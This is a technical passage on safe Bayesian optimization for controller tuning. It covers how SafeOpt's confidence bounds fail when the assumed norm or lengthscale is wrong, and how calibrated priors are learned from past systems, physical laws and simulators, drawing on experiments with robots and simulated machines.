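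Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 in two steps, first checking the bound without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel and produced 10,000 data sets for each, with 100 noisy measurements per data set. They fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the mean. The derived β would have been at least 10, since the norm is one of its two terms. On average, the bound failed for 2,727 of each function's 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

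The standard deviation exceeds the mean because the functions differed so much from each other. If every function had the same 27% chance of breaking the bound, the counts would have varied by only about 45 between functions. The reported spread is consistent with the bound failing almost every time for about a quarter of the functions and almost never for the rest. As with the strong-motored carts earlier, new measurements of the same kind will not help an engineer whose machine is in the quarter where the bound fails.

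Part of this split may come from where the researchers checked the bound. The preprint places all measurements between 0 and 1 but checks the functions between −2 and 2, whereas the published version mentions only the range from 0 to 1. Far from the data, the GP's uncertainty interval is −2 to 2, so a function that exceeds 2 there breaks the bound in every data set, whatever the noise.

### How often SafeOpt then makes an unsafe trial

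A wrong bound does harm only if the algorithm relies on it where it fails, so in the second step Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself, again on functions with a norm of 10. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe. Every setting except β was correct or slightly cautious, and the Lipschitz constant was 10% above their numerical estimate.

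On one test function, SafeOpt with β = 2 made unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With the derived β and the true norm of 10, it made none. With the derived β but an assumed norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the chosen δ of 1% allowed only about 100.

The text presents this function as just another random example, but the summary of results for all 100 functions shows that it was the worst of them:

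| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Assumed norm 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Assumed norm 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Assumed norm 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the function's maximum.

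The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the failure rate for the worst function was 13 times what δ allows, even though the average rate across functions was below 1%. Someone who tested the method on many functions and looked only at the average would have approved it.

The last two columns help explain why designers are tempted to use narrow bounds. With the correct norm, no trial was unsafe, but 30% of the runs never started. Doubling the assumed norm for extra protection raised this share to 68%.

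These tests were favourable to SafeOpt, because it was given the true kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant as a second safeguard. Fiedler and colleagues also tried a lengthscale four times too long, using the derived β. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since the worst function's rate cannot be lower than the average, but either would be around ten times the permitted rate.

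Some errors in the kernel matter less. The results hardly changed when the researchers used a squared exponential kernel to model functions from a rougher kernel with the same lengthscale. In one simulation from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), an algorithm with the wrong kernel also explored without an unsafe trial, although no theorem covered that case.

### When the assumed norm falls short

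Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, varied the norm limit more systematically. They compared SafeOpt with their own method, which tolerates a chosen share of unsafe trials. The constraint function, a weighted sum of kernel functions, had a norm of 1.69. SafeOpt measured it without noise, so β equaled the assumed norm B. Each run had 20 trials.

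No trial was unsafe when the kernel was correct and the assumed norm was at or above the true one. When the assumed norm was below the true one, more than 10% of trials were unsafe. The theorem behind SafeOpt explains the first result but does not predict the second, because a bound that is no longer guaranteed may still hold. The experiment used only one constraint function, so it doesn't show how far the assumed norm could fall below the true one in other systems before trials became unsafe.

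A lengthscale three times too long also pushed the share above 10%, even when B was at least as large as the norm under the correct kernel. In a further test with noisy measurements, Zhang and colleagues set B to ten times that norm, but SafeOpt with the long lengthscale still missed its safety target except when strong noise widened the intervals. No B would have been large enough, because the norm is infinite under a lengthscale that long, as with the bump function earlier.

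In runs of 50 trials with the long lengthscale, the share of trials so far that had been unsafe stayed above 30% for a long time, then gradually fell. The data eventually improved the model, but only after many unsafe trials.

### Why the error can stay hidden

Surprising measurements may not reveal an overconfident model in time, because the model also determines where the algorithm measures. Where the model is confident but wrong, its interval is narrow, so the algorithm is unlikely to measure there until that place is useful for another purpose, such as a promising trial. By then, taking the measurement is itself the risky action.

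Fitting the kernel to the data as they arrive can make this worse. Suppose the first two trials are close together and both give exactly 1, without noise. With s = 1, and with k for the kernel value between the two points, the logarithm of the likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{1+k}-\tfrac12\ln(1-k^2) .$$

This expression grows without limit as k approaches 1, which happens as the lengthscale goes to infinity. The best fit is therefore a constant function. A program that adopted this fit would certify every parameter as safe after two trials in one flat region.

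For this reason, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* keeps the kernel settings fixed throughout the run. When an algorithm collects its own data, intervals from a kernel fitted to those data are not guaranteed to contain the true function. Stenger and colleagues report that many other applications also fix the settings, but add that it is often unclear how to choose them for a truly unknown function. Fixed settings prevent the runaway fit in the example, but if the designer chose too long a lengthscale, it is not corrected during the run.

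The norm limit B is just as hard to check. The smallest-norm function that passes through a set of noise-free measurements has a norm no larger than the true function's, so the data give only a lower limit on the true norm. They can show that B is too small, but never that it is large enough. For example, measurements from a smooth part of the range are compatible with a small B even if the function drops steeply just outside that part.

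### The case for heuristic values

Engineers have used these heuristics successfully on real machines. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, SafeOpt tuned the two gains of a quadrotor's position controller with β = 2. In each trial, the quadrotor had to move one metre, and a trial counted as unsafe if the controller performed significantly worse than the initial one. The search range deliberately included gains that would certainly have caused a crash. In 30 flights, SafeOpt found a much better controller and never tried an unsafe one. Stenger and colleagues list further applications of safe Bayesian optimization to rotational drives, a pendulum and a walking robot. Fiedler and colleagues mention a particle accelerator and accept that a fixed β can be a useful heuristic.

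Stenger and colleagues mention a 2019 application with β = 2 in which wrong kernel settings reportedly caused safety violations.

The simulations would also lead us to expect successes. With β = 2, about 96% of the simulated runs were safe on average. If ten laboratories each made one run on a function of this kind, all ten would report success about two times out of three. The quadrotor's 30 safe flights are similarly weak evidence. Even if we treat them as independent, they are compatible with a failure probability of nearly 10% per flight.

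A low β may also work because another setting compensates for it. For the quadrotor, the lengthscale was 0.05 in a search range 0.7 wide, so each flight certified only a small neighbourhood. In the earlier example, β = 2 with a lengthscale of 0.5 instead of 1 certifies a distance of 0.24, just inside the 0.25 that the correct settings allow. Practitioners who choose short lengthscales may be safer than their β suggests. However, how much compensation is needed depends on the unknown function, and someone who copies β = 2 from a successful paper without its short lengthscale may lose the protection.

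Fiedler and colleagues' more basic objection follows from their point that hard safety rules out a tuning phase. If an engineer finds a good β by trial and error, any failures along the way should count toward the total. If the engineer instead takes β from experience with other machines, the optimization is cautious and may suit many tasks, but it has no safety guarantee for this machine. They decline to compare their version of SafeOpt with the heuristic one because the two solve different problems. Where a few failures are tolerable, the heuristic may be the better choice, since it starts exploring in nearly every run.

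Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, point out that replacing the heuristic with the derived β in controller tuning requires a norm limit, B, which engineers currently have no way to obtain from what they usually know about a plant. An engineer may know the mass of an arm or how sharply its performance can change when a gain changes, but cannot calculate B from either. Zhang and colleagues also could not calculate the norm when they applied SafeOpt to real film ratings, so they set B to 3.

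*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the widespread use of heuristics to assumptions that are hard to verify in practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt and its relatives are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a norm limit. Their alternative, LoSBO, bases its safety on limits on the function's slope and the measurement noise instead.

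## How does the safety requirement change which prior is best?

An engineer who cannot calculate the right norm limit or lengthscale must risk making the prior either too narrow or too wide. A prior that is too narrow can lead to damage to the machine on the first exploratory trial, while one that is too wide requires extra trials or, at worst, leaves the machine running with its old settings. Because damaging the machine is so much worse, the best prior for safe exploration is usually wider than the one that predicts most accurately.

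*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* shows both errors on one test function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt ran unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1. When it assumed 25, it explored too cautiously to find the best parameters in the trials available. In simulated robot tasks, a low assumed norm also led to frequent violations, such as crashes of a lunar lander, while a high one mostly led to slow exploration or an early stop.

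Practitioners of safe Bayesian optimization already lean toward caution in their choice of kernel. According to Stenger and colleagues, they most often use a short lengthscale with a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the squared exponential kernel.

### How exploration gets stuck

Suppose SafeOpt, again without a Lipschitz constant, starts from one safe setting, where a noise-free trial gave a value 1 above the threshold. With a lengthscale and variance of 1, the earlier formula gives a certified distance of $\sqrt{\ln(1+1/B^2)}$, which is close to 1/B when the norm limit B is large. The candidate settings lie on a grid with a spacing of 0.05.

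| Assumed norm B | Certified distance | New settings certified on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.246 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0998 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0 |

With B = 25, the algorithm may only repeat the first trial, which adds no information. Every informative trial is outside the certified range. A finer grid would let exploration continue, but in very small steps.

Noise makes this worse. If each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single trial is no longer enough to certify even the starting setting when B = 25, because the lower bound there is about 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The algorithm would need at least seven measurements there to confirm from data that the setting is safe, which the engineer had already specified.

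Even with a valid prior, the search can get stuck if the starting setting is poor. With B = 4 and a first value only 0.2 above the threshold, the certified distance falls to just under 0.05, so no neighbour on the grid can be certified as safe. This may partly explain why 30% of the runs with the correct norm in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments never started.

A moderate overestimate of the norm also reduces exploration. In *PACSBO* (2024), SafeOpt was given a norm of 10 for a function whose norm was 2, and it explored less than a competing method that estimated the norm from data.

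### Why nobody can say what "very conservative" means

Fiedler and colleagues object to choosing an enormous B and accepting slow exploration, because users cannot judge which value would be conservative. Mathematicians can express the RKHS norm in several ways, for instance as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, but none of these expressions gives engineers the numerical limit they need.

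A simple calculation shows how badly intuition can fail. Take the bump $f(z)=\exp(-z^2/(2w^2))$ and a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1. The squared norm of the bump is

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \frac{w^2}{\sqrt{2w^2-1}} \quad \text{for } w > 1/\sqrt2 ,$$

and it is infinite for narrower bumps. A bump of width 0.75 has a norm of 1.26, one of width 0.71 has a norm of 2.4, and one of width 0.70 has an infinite norm. Yet the graphs of the widest and narrowest of these bumps never differ by more than about 0.05. An engineer who expects a width of 0.75 and multiplies the norm by ten for safety is protected if the true width is 0.71, but not if it is 0.70.

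The lengthscale and variance are easier to handle, because a shorter lengthscale or a larger variance always widens the GP's standard deviation. Data from similar machines can then help decide how wide it needs to be.

### Why the best predictor can be the wrong prior

The usual way to fit a prior to past data is to maximize the marginal likelihood, which is the measurements' probability density under the model. This favors priors that predict well on average. Suppose that 20 past measurements, treated as independent, differed from the prior mean by 0.2 in 19 cases and by 1.0 in one. The normal distribution with the highest likelihood has a standard deviation of 0.30. Its interval of plus or minus two standard deviations contains 19 of the 20 measurements, or 95%, so it looks well calibrated. But this prior is wrong for a controller if the machine came close to damage at the one measurement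 outside the interval.

Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, studied such errors in meta-learning, which here means learning a prior from data on several related systems. They trained GP priors on ten functions with ten measurements each. Their earlier method PACOH, which restrains the parameters of the learned prior, produced 95% intervals that stayed narrow even far from the data and did not contain most of the true function.

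They then used several learned priors for ordinary Bayesian optimization, which has no safety limits. Optimization with priors from PACOH and from plain maximization of the marginal likelihood stalled early at mediocre solutions. An overconfident model can rule out the region that contains the best parameters, so the program never tries them. Under safety limits, the same overconfidence can lead the program to certify a dangerous trial as safe.

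### Calibration first, then sharpness

In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) choose a prior by first requiring its uncertainty intervals to be wide enough on past data, then looking for the narrowest intervals that meet this requirement. The past data come from systems similar to the new one, such as earlier tuning runs of the same robot under other conditions.

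To test a lengthscale ℓ and variance s², they fit a GP to some of the measurements from one system, $D_{\text{tr}}$, and use it to predict the rest, $D_{\text{te}}$. They compute intervals $I_\alpha$ for 20 confidence levels α, equally spaced between 0.8 and 1.0. The calibration frequency is the share of these levels at which the intervals contain at least the stated proportion of the remaining measurements:

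$$c(D_{\text{tr}},D_{\text{te}}) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf 1\!\left[\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{te}}: y\in I_\alpha(x)\}}{|D_{\text{te}}|}\ge\alpha\right].$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

On the 20 measurements above, the likelihood fit fails this test at four of the 20 levels. Its standard deviation is 0.30, which gives intervals that contain 95% of the measurements at every level below 100%. That is enough for the 15 levels up to 95% but too little for the next four. The interval at 100% is infinite and always passes, so the calibration frequency is 0.80. The smallest standard deviation that passes at all 20 levels is 0.49, about two-thirds larger.

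During a real run, the model has to be reliable after every number of measurements. Rothfuss and colleagues therefore repeat the test for every early portion of every data set. With $T_i$ measurements from system i, they fit the GP to the first t and predict the others, for each t from 1 to $T_i-1$:

$$C(\ell,s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{T_i-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i-1} c(D_{i,\le t},D_{i,>t}).$$

They average the GP's standard deviation at the remaining points in the same way to obtain a measure of width, W(ℓ, s). The chosen prior solves

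$$\min_{\ell,\,s}\; W(\ell,s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\ell,s)\ge 1 .$$

Since C cannot exceed 1, the prior has to pass at every level, for every early portion of every data set, which is stricter than ordinary calibration. When only the last measurement remains, the proportion inside the interval is either 0 or 1, so that measurement must lie inside the 80% interval. A perfectly calibrated prior would meet this condition for 80% of systems, but it would meet it for all of 20 independent systems only about 1% of the time. The rule therefore favours intervals that are wider than their stated confidence requires, which errs on the side of safety.

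Rothfuss and colleagues require a calibration frequency of 1 for the model of the safety constraint, but they accept 0.95 for the model of the performance objective, because a wrong prediction of performance only wastes a trial.

### Searching along the frontier

Testing a single pair of lengthscale and variance values takes 15,960 GP fits with 20 data sets of 400 measurements, each in its original and reversed order. To run fewer tests, Rothfuss and colleagues use an algorithm they call frontier search. It relies on the fact that a shorter lengthscale or a larger variance makes the intervals wider, and that wider intervals are usually better calibrated.

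Each candidate is a pair of values, so the candidates can be plotted on a plane with wider priors toward the upper right. If a pair passes the calibration test, every pair above and to the right of it should pass too, but with wider intervals, so none of them can be better and all can be eliminated. If a pair fails, every pair below and to the left should also fail, so those can be eliminated too. The remaining candidates lie between two staircase-shaped frontiers, one made of pairs that passed and the other of pairs that failed. The algorithm finds the rectangle between the frontiers with the most room for improvement. It then tests the point in that rectangle that leaves the least room for improvement in the worse of the two outcomes, pass or fail.

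Frontier search needs a number of tests that grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{1.59}$ to reduce the possible loss of sharpness to a fraction ε of its initial limit. A grid search needs $(1/\varepsilon+1)^2$ tests. For ε = 1/32, the grid takes 1,089 tests. The theorem gives 243 for frontier search, although adding up the rounds in its proof gives 363. In practice, frontier search came very close to the best solution in 20 tests for the robot described below.

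The monotonicity is only partly proven. The width provably falls as the lengthscale grows, but Rothfuss and colleagues describe the corresponding fall in calibration as an empirical regularity. This pattern fails when the prior variance is smaller than the variance of the data. A longer lengthscale can then improve calibration, because each measurement influences predictions farther away, so they return more slowly to a prior that is too narrow. To avoid this, Rothfuss and colleagues rescale the data and search only prior variances of at least 1.

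A larger prior variance can also make calibration worse, because it makes the GP give more weight to noisy measurements. Suppose the true value at a point is 0, the prior mean is 0, and one measurement with noise variance 1 gives 2. With a prior variance of 1, the GP predicts 1 with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 2.16, which includes the true value. With a prior variance of 4, it predicts 1.6 with an interval from 0.13 to 3.07, which excludes the true value.

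Such exceptions to monotonicity matter little for safety. They may cause the search to miss a sharper prior, but the algorithm still only returns pairs that have passed the test themselves. The one exception is the pair at the widest corner of the map, which the algorithm assumes is calibrated.

### Learning the shape of the prior

Data from past systems often show where good or dangerous settings tend to lie, which a lengthscale and a variance do not specify. If a certain combination of gains made every earlier machine vibrate, the prior for the next machine should predict vibration at that combination before the first trial.

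To learn such patterns, Rothfuss and colleagues use F-PACOH, the method that they introduced in 2021 to cure the overconfidence of PACOH. Neural networks with parameters θ supply the GP's mean and kernel. Training minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(-\frac{\ln Z_i(\theta)}{T_i}+\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{nT_i}\Big)\,\mathbb E_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\theta^X\,\|\,\rho^X)\big]\right).$$

$Z_i$ is the marginal likelihood of data set i, so the first term rewards a good fit. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the predictions of the learned prior $\rho_\theta$ at a set of points X with those of a plain GP $\rho$ that has a zero mean and wide intervals. The KL divergence is zero if two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. Half of the points come from the past data and half are random points from the whole range. The first term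 can pull the learned prior away from the plain GP where past data are plentiful, but only the second term acts where there are none, so the learned prior stays wide there.

For 20 systems with 400 measurements each, the weight of the second term is 0.224, and almost all of that comes from $1/\sqrt n$. Taking more measurements per system would hardly change the weight, but using four times as many systems would halve it. Consistent with this, doubling the number of past systems improved the optimization much more than doubling the measurements from each.

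In the tests in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, F-PACOH produced well-calibrated intervals, while a plain GP was too cautious and PACOH was far too confident. But F-PACOH gets its caution from the plain GP, and if that GP is overconfident, F-PACOH pulls the learned prior toward overconfidence. Rothfuss and colleagues' 2022 method, SaMBO (Safe Meta-Bayesian Optimization), therefore uses frontier search to set the plain GP's lengthscale and variance before running F-PACOH.

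The learned prior replaces the plain GP without having to pass the same calibration test. *Meta-learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) points out that F-PACOH is not a calibration method and suggests combining it with one that reduces calibration error directly.

### What the experiments found

Rothfuss and colleagues tested SaMBO in 2022 on two families of artificial functions and on a simulated precision robot for inspecting silicon wafers. The robot task was to choose three controller gains that reduce the position error without causing harmful vibration. The related systems were the same robot making movements of different lengths, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres.

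| Test | Past systems | Measurements per system |
|---|---|---|
| Camelback function with random waves | 40 | 100 |
| Random Eggholder functions | 40 | 200 |
| Precision robot | 20 | 400 |

They first tested whether calibration predicts safety. For a grid of lengthscales and variances, they ran 200 trials on the simulated robot with GoOSE, a relative of SafeOpt that expands the safe set only toward promising settings. No prior with a calibration frequency of 1 led to a violation. The plotted scores for the whole grid, including priors that did cause violations, ranged only from about 0.998 to 1. The test must therefore require a frequency of exactly 1, even though 0.998 would look excellent in most forecasting problems.

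They then compared SaMBO with SafeOpt and GoOSE on at least four new systems per test, with five runs on each. None of the methods violated a constraint. The two older algorithms also used the lengthscales and variances from frontier search, so their safety is evidence for the calibration rule, and any difference in speed shows the effect of the learned prior. SaMBO approached the best solution much faster in all three tests. On the Camelback functions, GoOSE with a plain GP was still more than 0.1 short of the best value after 100 trials. SaMBO's gap was at most about 0.02, even when it learned from only 10 past systems.

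The extra computation was modest. For 20 systems with 400 measurements each, frontier search took about a minute and a half on 16 processor cores, and F-PACOH took about four minutes.

The absence of violations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if the runs were independent, 20 safe runs would be compatible with a failure probability of 14% per run. The five runs on each system are not independent, because a prior that is wrong for a system is wrong in all five. If the outcome depended entirely on the system, four safe systems would be compatible with a failure rate above 50%.

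Rothfuss and colleagues used a simulation because they also wanted to try unsafe priors. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) tuned the real machine, but with lengthscales set by hand and β = 3. Its version of SafeOpt reduced the average position error by 56% compared with the manufacturer's automatic tuner. This supports safe Bayesian optimization on this machine but does not test the learned prior.

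### What past data cannot reveal

SaMBO's theorem concerns the speed of frontier search and does not guarantee safety. A safety proof would need a bound that holds at all settings simultaneously, while the calibration test checks only settings that have been measured. If the constraint has a narrow unsafe dip that no earlier trial came near, the prior may certify the dip as safe even when every past measurement lies inside its interval. The highest level tested is about 99%, so the test also provides little evidence about rarer errors.

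The calibration test also doesn't check whether a prior would have recognized an unsafe setting, because the data contain only safe trials. Rothfuss and colleagues collected them by running SafeOpt with cautious settings, to imitate real practice. The test can still detect some bad priors, because a prior must predict each system's later measurements from its first few, and the later ones usually lie further from the starting point. A prior with a lengthscale that is far too long would often fail to predict them well.

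Behaviour inside the safe region can be unrepresentative of behaviour at its edge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* illustrates this with the system $x_{k+1}=ax_k$, which returns to rest if a = 0.9999 and grows without bound if a = 1.0001. Starting from 1, the state after 100,000 steps is about 0.00005 in the first case and about 22,000 in the second. A performance measure based on distance from rest therefore changes gently among stable settings and extremely steeply beyond them. A prior fitted only to stable settings would imply that the function is just as smooth across the boundary.

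More parameters make both problems worse, since the same number of past trials covers a smaller share of the possible settings. F-PACOH then falls back on the plain GP over most of the range, which keeps it cautious but loses much of the speed. Rothfuss and colleagues also warn that their method may fail to ensure safety if there is too little past data or if the new system differs systematically from the old ones. In either case, the prior could pass every test on the old systems and still be too narrow for the new one.

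## Where can a trustworthy prior come from, and how can it be tested before use?

Rothfuss and colleagues took their priors from earlier runs of similar machines. An engineer can also build a prior from physical laws, from the tolerances of the machine's parts or from a simulator. Each source leaves something out, and testing the prior before use can reveal the omission only if the test systems include whatever was left out.

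### Physical laws

Physics usually settles the form of the dynamics and leaves some terms open. Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020), in *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*, put such knowledge into the kernel of a GP. They assume that the unknown part of the dynamics is close to a polynomial around a known resting point, and they measure the states x and y from that point. Their kernel is

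$$k(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_j^2\,\big(x^\top y\big)^j .$$

Each α sets how far the terms of one degree may vary. There is no constant term, because an unknown force at the resting point would set the system moving. If the engineer trusts the known equations up to the second degree, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ can be small and the rest large. If a symmetry allows only odd powers, the engineer can drop the even terms.

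Trusting the low-degree terms too much is most harmful near the resting point, where exploration starts. For example, suppose there is one state variable, with $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=0.01$ and $\alpha_3=1$, and the linear coefficient in the known equations is wrong by 0.1. The resulting error is a tenth of the prior's standard deviation at x = 1, but seven standard deviations at x = 0.1.

Assuming a false symmetry is worse, because data cannot correct it. For example, the torque from gravity on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle, and the Taylor series of sine contains only odd powers of the angle. A load that hangs off to one side adds a cosine term, which contains only even powers. A kernel without even terms cannot represent this load.

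### Tolerances and simulators

Tolerances give a range for each constant, such as 1.75 to 2.25 kg for each link of the robot arm. Together, these ranges form an initial uncertainty set. This prior assumes that every part met its specification and still does, and that the equations include every constant that matters.

Treating the deviations as independent can make such a set too narrow. If the arm's three link masses vary independently and uniformly over their ranges, their total stays within 0.5 kg of the nominal value about 96% of the time. But if all three links come from one overweight batch, the total can be off by 0.75 kg.

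A simulator can include effects that are hard to write down by hand. Wendl and colleagues' prior combines a simulator's predictions with an upper bound on the gap between those predictions and reality, so its reliability depends entirely on that bound. An engineer can compare the simulator with the machine only where the machine can safely go, so the largest gap found there is only a lower bound on the largest gap overall.

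An error cap tested only on small commands can fail on larger ones. Suppose the simulator predicts that a command u moves the cart by 2.2u, while the motor actually moves it by 2u + 5u³. For commands up to 0.2, the two differ by at most 0.016, so the engineer sets the cap at 0.03, about twice that. With disturbances of up to 0.05, the controller may then use a command of 0.418 at position 0, because the predicted position plus both margins stays just within the limit of 1. The cart actually lands at 1.20, even without a disturbance.

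### Training a prior on many systems

Lew and colleagues combine several of these sources. Known equations supply h, engineering ranges determine which systems to simulate, and a neural network learns from the simulated data how g varies between systems. Trajectories from earlier operation of real robots could serve as well. The training method, called ALPaCA, works as follows:

1. Draw J systems at random from the ranges and record T steps of each.
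2. For each system, start from the prior and predict every next state in turn, updating the weights by linear regression after each step.
3. Score the predictions by the probability density that they gave to the states that actually followed.
4. Adjust the network's features, the prior mean $\bar\theta_0$ and the confidence matrix $\Lambda_0$ to raise the score, and repeat.

In symbols, the training maximizes

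$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ln p\big(x^j_{t+1}\mid x^j_0,\dots,x^j_t,\,u^j_0,\dots,u^j_t\big).$$

If the model predicts one state variable with variance v and makes an error e, the prediction contributes $-\tfrac12\ln v - e^2/(2v)$, up to a constant. A narrow prediction therefore scores well if it is right and badly if it is wrong. Only the term with t = 0 depends on the prior alone. Later terms measure how well the model predicts once it has data from the system, which matters less for the first action.

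For a free-floating robot, Lew and colleagues used a network with two layers of 64 units and 32 features per state variable. For the arm, they used 128 units and 64 features. The state variables share the hidden layers, and each has its own final matrix that selects its features.

While the robot operates, only the weights in the network's last layer change. Linear regression computes them exactly, and the bound in Theorem 1 relies on this. Updating the whole network would be more flexible, but Lew and colleagues point out that the optimization would then be non-convex, which makes guarantees hard to obtain.

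They add two penalties to the training, known as regularizers. The first applies to the network's weight matrices W:

$$\alpha_{\perp}\sum_{i}\sum_{\ell}\big\|I-W_\ell^{i\top}W_\ell^{i}\big\|_F^2 .$$

The index i runs over the state variables and ℓ over the layers, and the norm sums the squares of all entries. The penalty discourages features that duplicate each other. Distinct features can represent more functions, which makes the capacity assumption more plausible, and they make the regression more reliable.

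The second penalty is meant to reduce β, and with it the size of the confidence sets:

$$\alpha_{\beta}\sum_i \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Lambda_{i,T}^{-\top}\Lambda_{i,T}^{-1}\big)\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Lambda_{i,0}^{-\top}\Lambda_{i,0}^{-1}\big).$$

If no eigenvalue of $\Lambda_{i,0}$ exceeds 1, the product of the traces limits the square of the eigenvalue ratio in β. But $\Lambda_{i,0}^{-1}$ is also the prior covariance of the weights, apart from the factor σ², so the penalty favours a narrow prior. The network can compensate with larger features, but nothing forces it to do so fully. Wu (2020) proves in *ALPaCA vs. GP-based Prior Learning* that a linear change of the features with a matching change of the prior leaves every prediction the same. Lew and colleagues accept the penalty provided the trained model still meets the capacity and calibration assumptions, so the engineer has to test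 the prior after training.

### What the experiments showed

The main simulations used the free-floating robot with a payload. Besides the mass, Lew and colleagues varied the moment of inertia between 0.30 and 0.70 kg·m² and shifted the centre of mass by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. A run counted as a success if the robot met every constraint and reached the goal. The table gives the success rates from the main runs and from separate tests of sensitivity to noise, with 250 runs for each setting.

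| Allowed failure probability δ | Main runs | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 90.5% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 88.8% | 93.2% | 82.8% |

Every rate is at least the required 1 − δ, although the 90.0% rate has a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. With low noise, raising δ from 10% to 50% made no difference. Lew and colleagues suspect that most failures there came from computing the tube with a finite number of samples.

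These figures are weak evidence about the prior because the test payloads came from the same ranges as the training payloads, and the success rate depends on noise, sampling and the planner as well as on errors in the prior.

The arm was safe in both reported runs, one with light links of 1.85 kg and one with heavier links. Lew and colleagues note that an even lighter arm would have left the initial safe set within a second. The training range included links as light as 1.75 kg, which suggests that the initial set was not safe for every arm the prior allowed.

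A hardware test of the method used a robot of about 16 kg that floats on air bearings over a granite table. Its eight gas thrusters give at most 0.4 newtons each. The training systems had masses from 8 to 40 kg and an extra force of up to 0.3 newtons in each direction to represent a tilt of the table. With such a wide prior, the robot could not certify a path to the goal at first. It began with almost no thrust, because stronger thrust could have violated a constraint for some of the masses still possible. This was enough to measure the tilt. Two further manoeuvres with larger forces revealed the mass and inertia, and the robot then reached the goal without violating a constraint.

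The method also worked with other obstacle layouts and with a payload that the robot had grasped, whereas a controller that ignored the uncertainty about the dynamics hit obstacles. In some runs the robot did not reach the goal because the estimated weights swung widely due to noise and differences between simulation and reality, the planner found no solution, or the gas tanks were too empty. The fallback worked in these runs, and the robot kept exploring inside the initial safe set.

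The tilt caused no harm because the designers had thought of it and included it in training. They list unmodelled friction and the decreasing mass of the gas tanks among the remaining difficulties.

### Widening the prior

*Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar model to a smaller unknown. It uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller keeps the system safe by limiting how fast h may fall, and this limit reaches zero at the edge. The only unknown it needs is therefore the effect of the unmodelled dynamics on the rate of change of h, which is a single number in each state.

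To achieve calibration, Wang and colleagues keep the prior covariance fixed during training and suggest choosing its scale σ₀ large enough to cover the true weights. σ₀ also describes the noise in their formulas, and every later interval is proportional to it, so doubling σ₀ permanently doubles the intervals. If only the spread of the weights were doubled, mainly the early intervals would widen, since data would remove the extra width.

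The theorem of Wang and colleagues also requires a large multiplier β. With the ten features of their first experiment and a 5% risk setting, β is at least 6.7 before any data are collected. They call the theoretical value too conservative in practice and use 1.96, which removes much of the width that a large σ₀ provides.

The controller was tested in 2023 on a simulated point that moves around obstacles. After training on 20 past tasks and receiving 20 measurements from a known safe path, it followed almost the same route as a controller given the true dynamics. With three obstacles and no further data, it did much better than a plain GP and a worst-case controller, neither of which found a path to the target.

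The learned model was faster without new measurements than with them. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a rough, biased estimate that carried a greater risk of unsafe behaviour. Higher speed can therefore indicate that the prior is overconfident.

*Bayesian Meta-Learning on Control Barrier Functions with Data from On-Board Sensors* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) trains a prior for the shapes of obstacles instead of the dynamics. A simulated vehicle with a laser scanner learned each obstacle's outline from a few points and reached its goal with a cumulative error of 618, compared with 1,010 for a plain GP. The guarantee needs the same capacity and calibration assumptions, but about shapes, so an obstacle unlike those in the training data can invalidate it.

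### Coverage as a condition of training

Yuan and Doan (2024), in *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification*, build calibration into training. Their method, Trust-Bayes, maximizes the likelihood only among priors whose intervals contain a required share of past measurements, both before and after the model receives data from a system. They include the condition on the prior because early control in safe exploration depends mainly on the prior. Frontier search imposes a similar condition, but only on a lengthscale and a variance.

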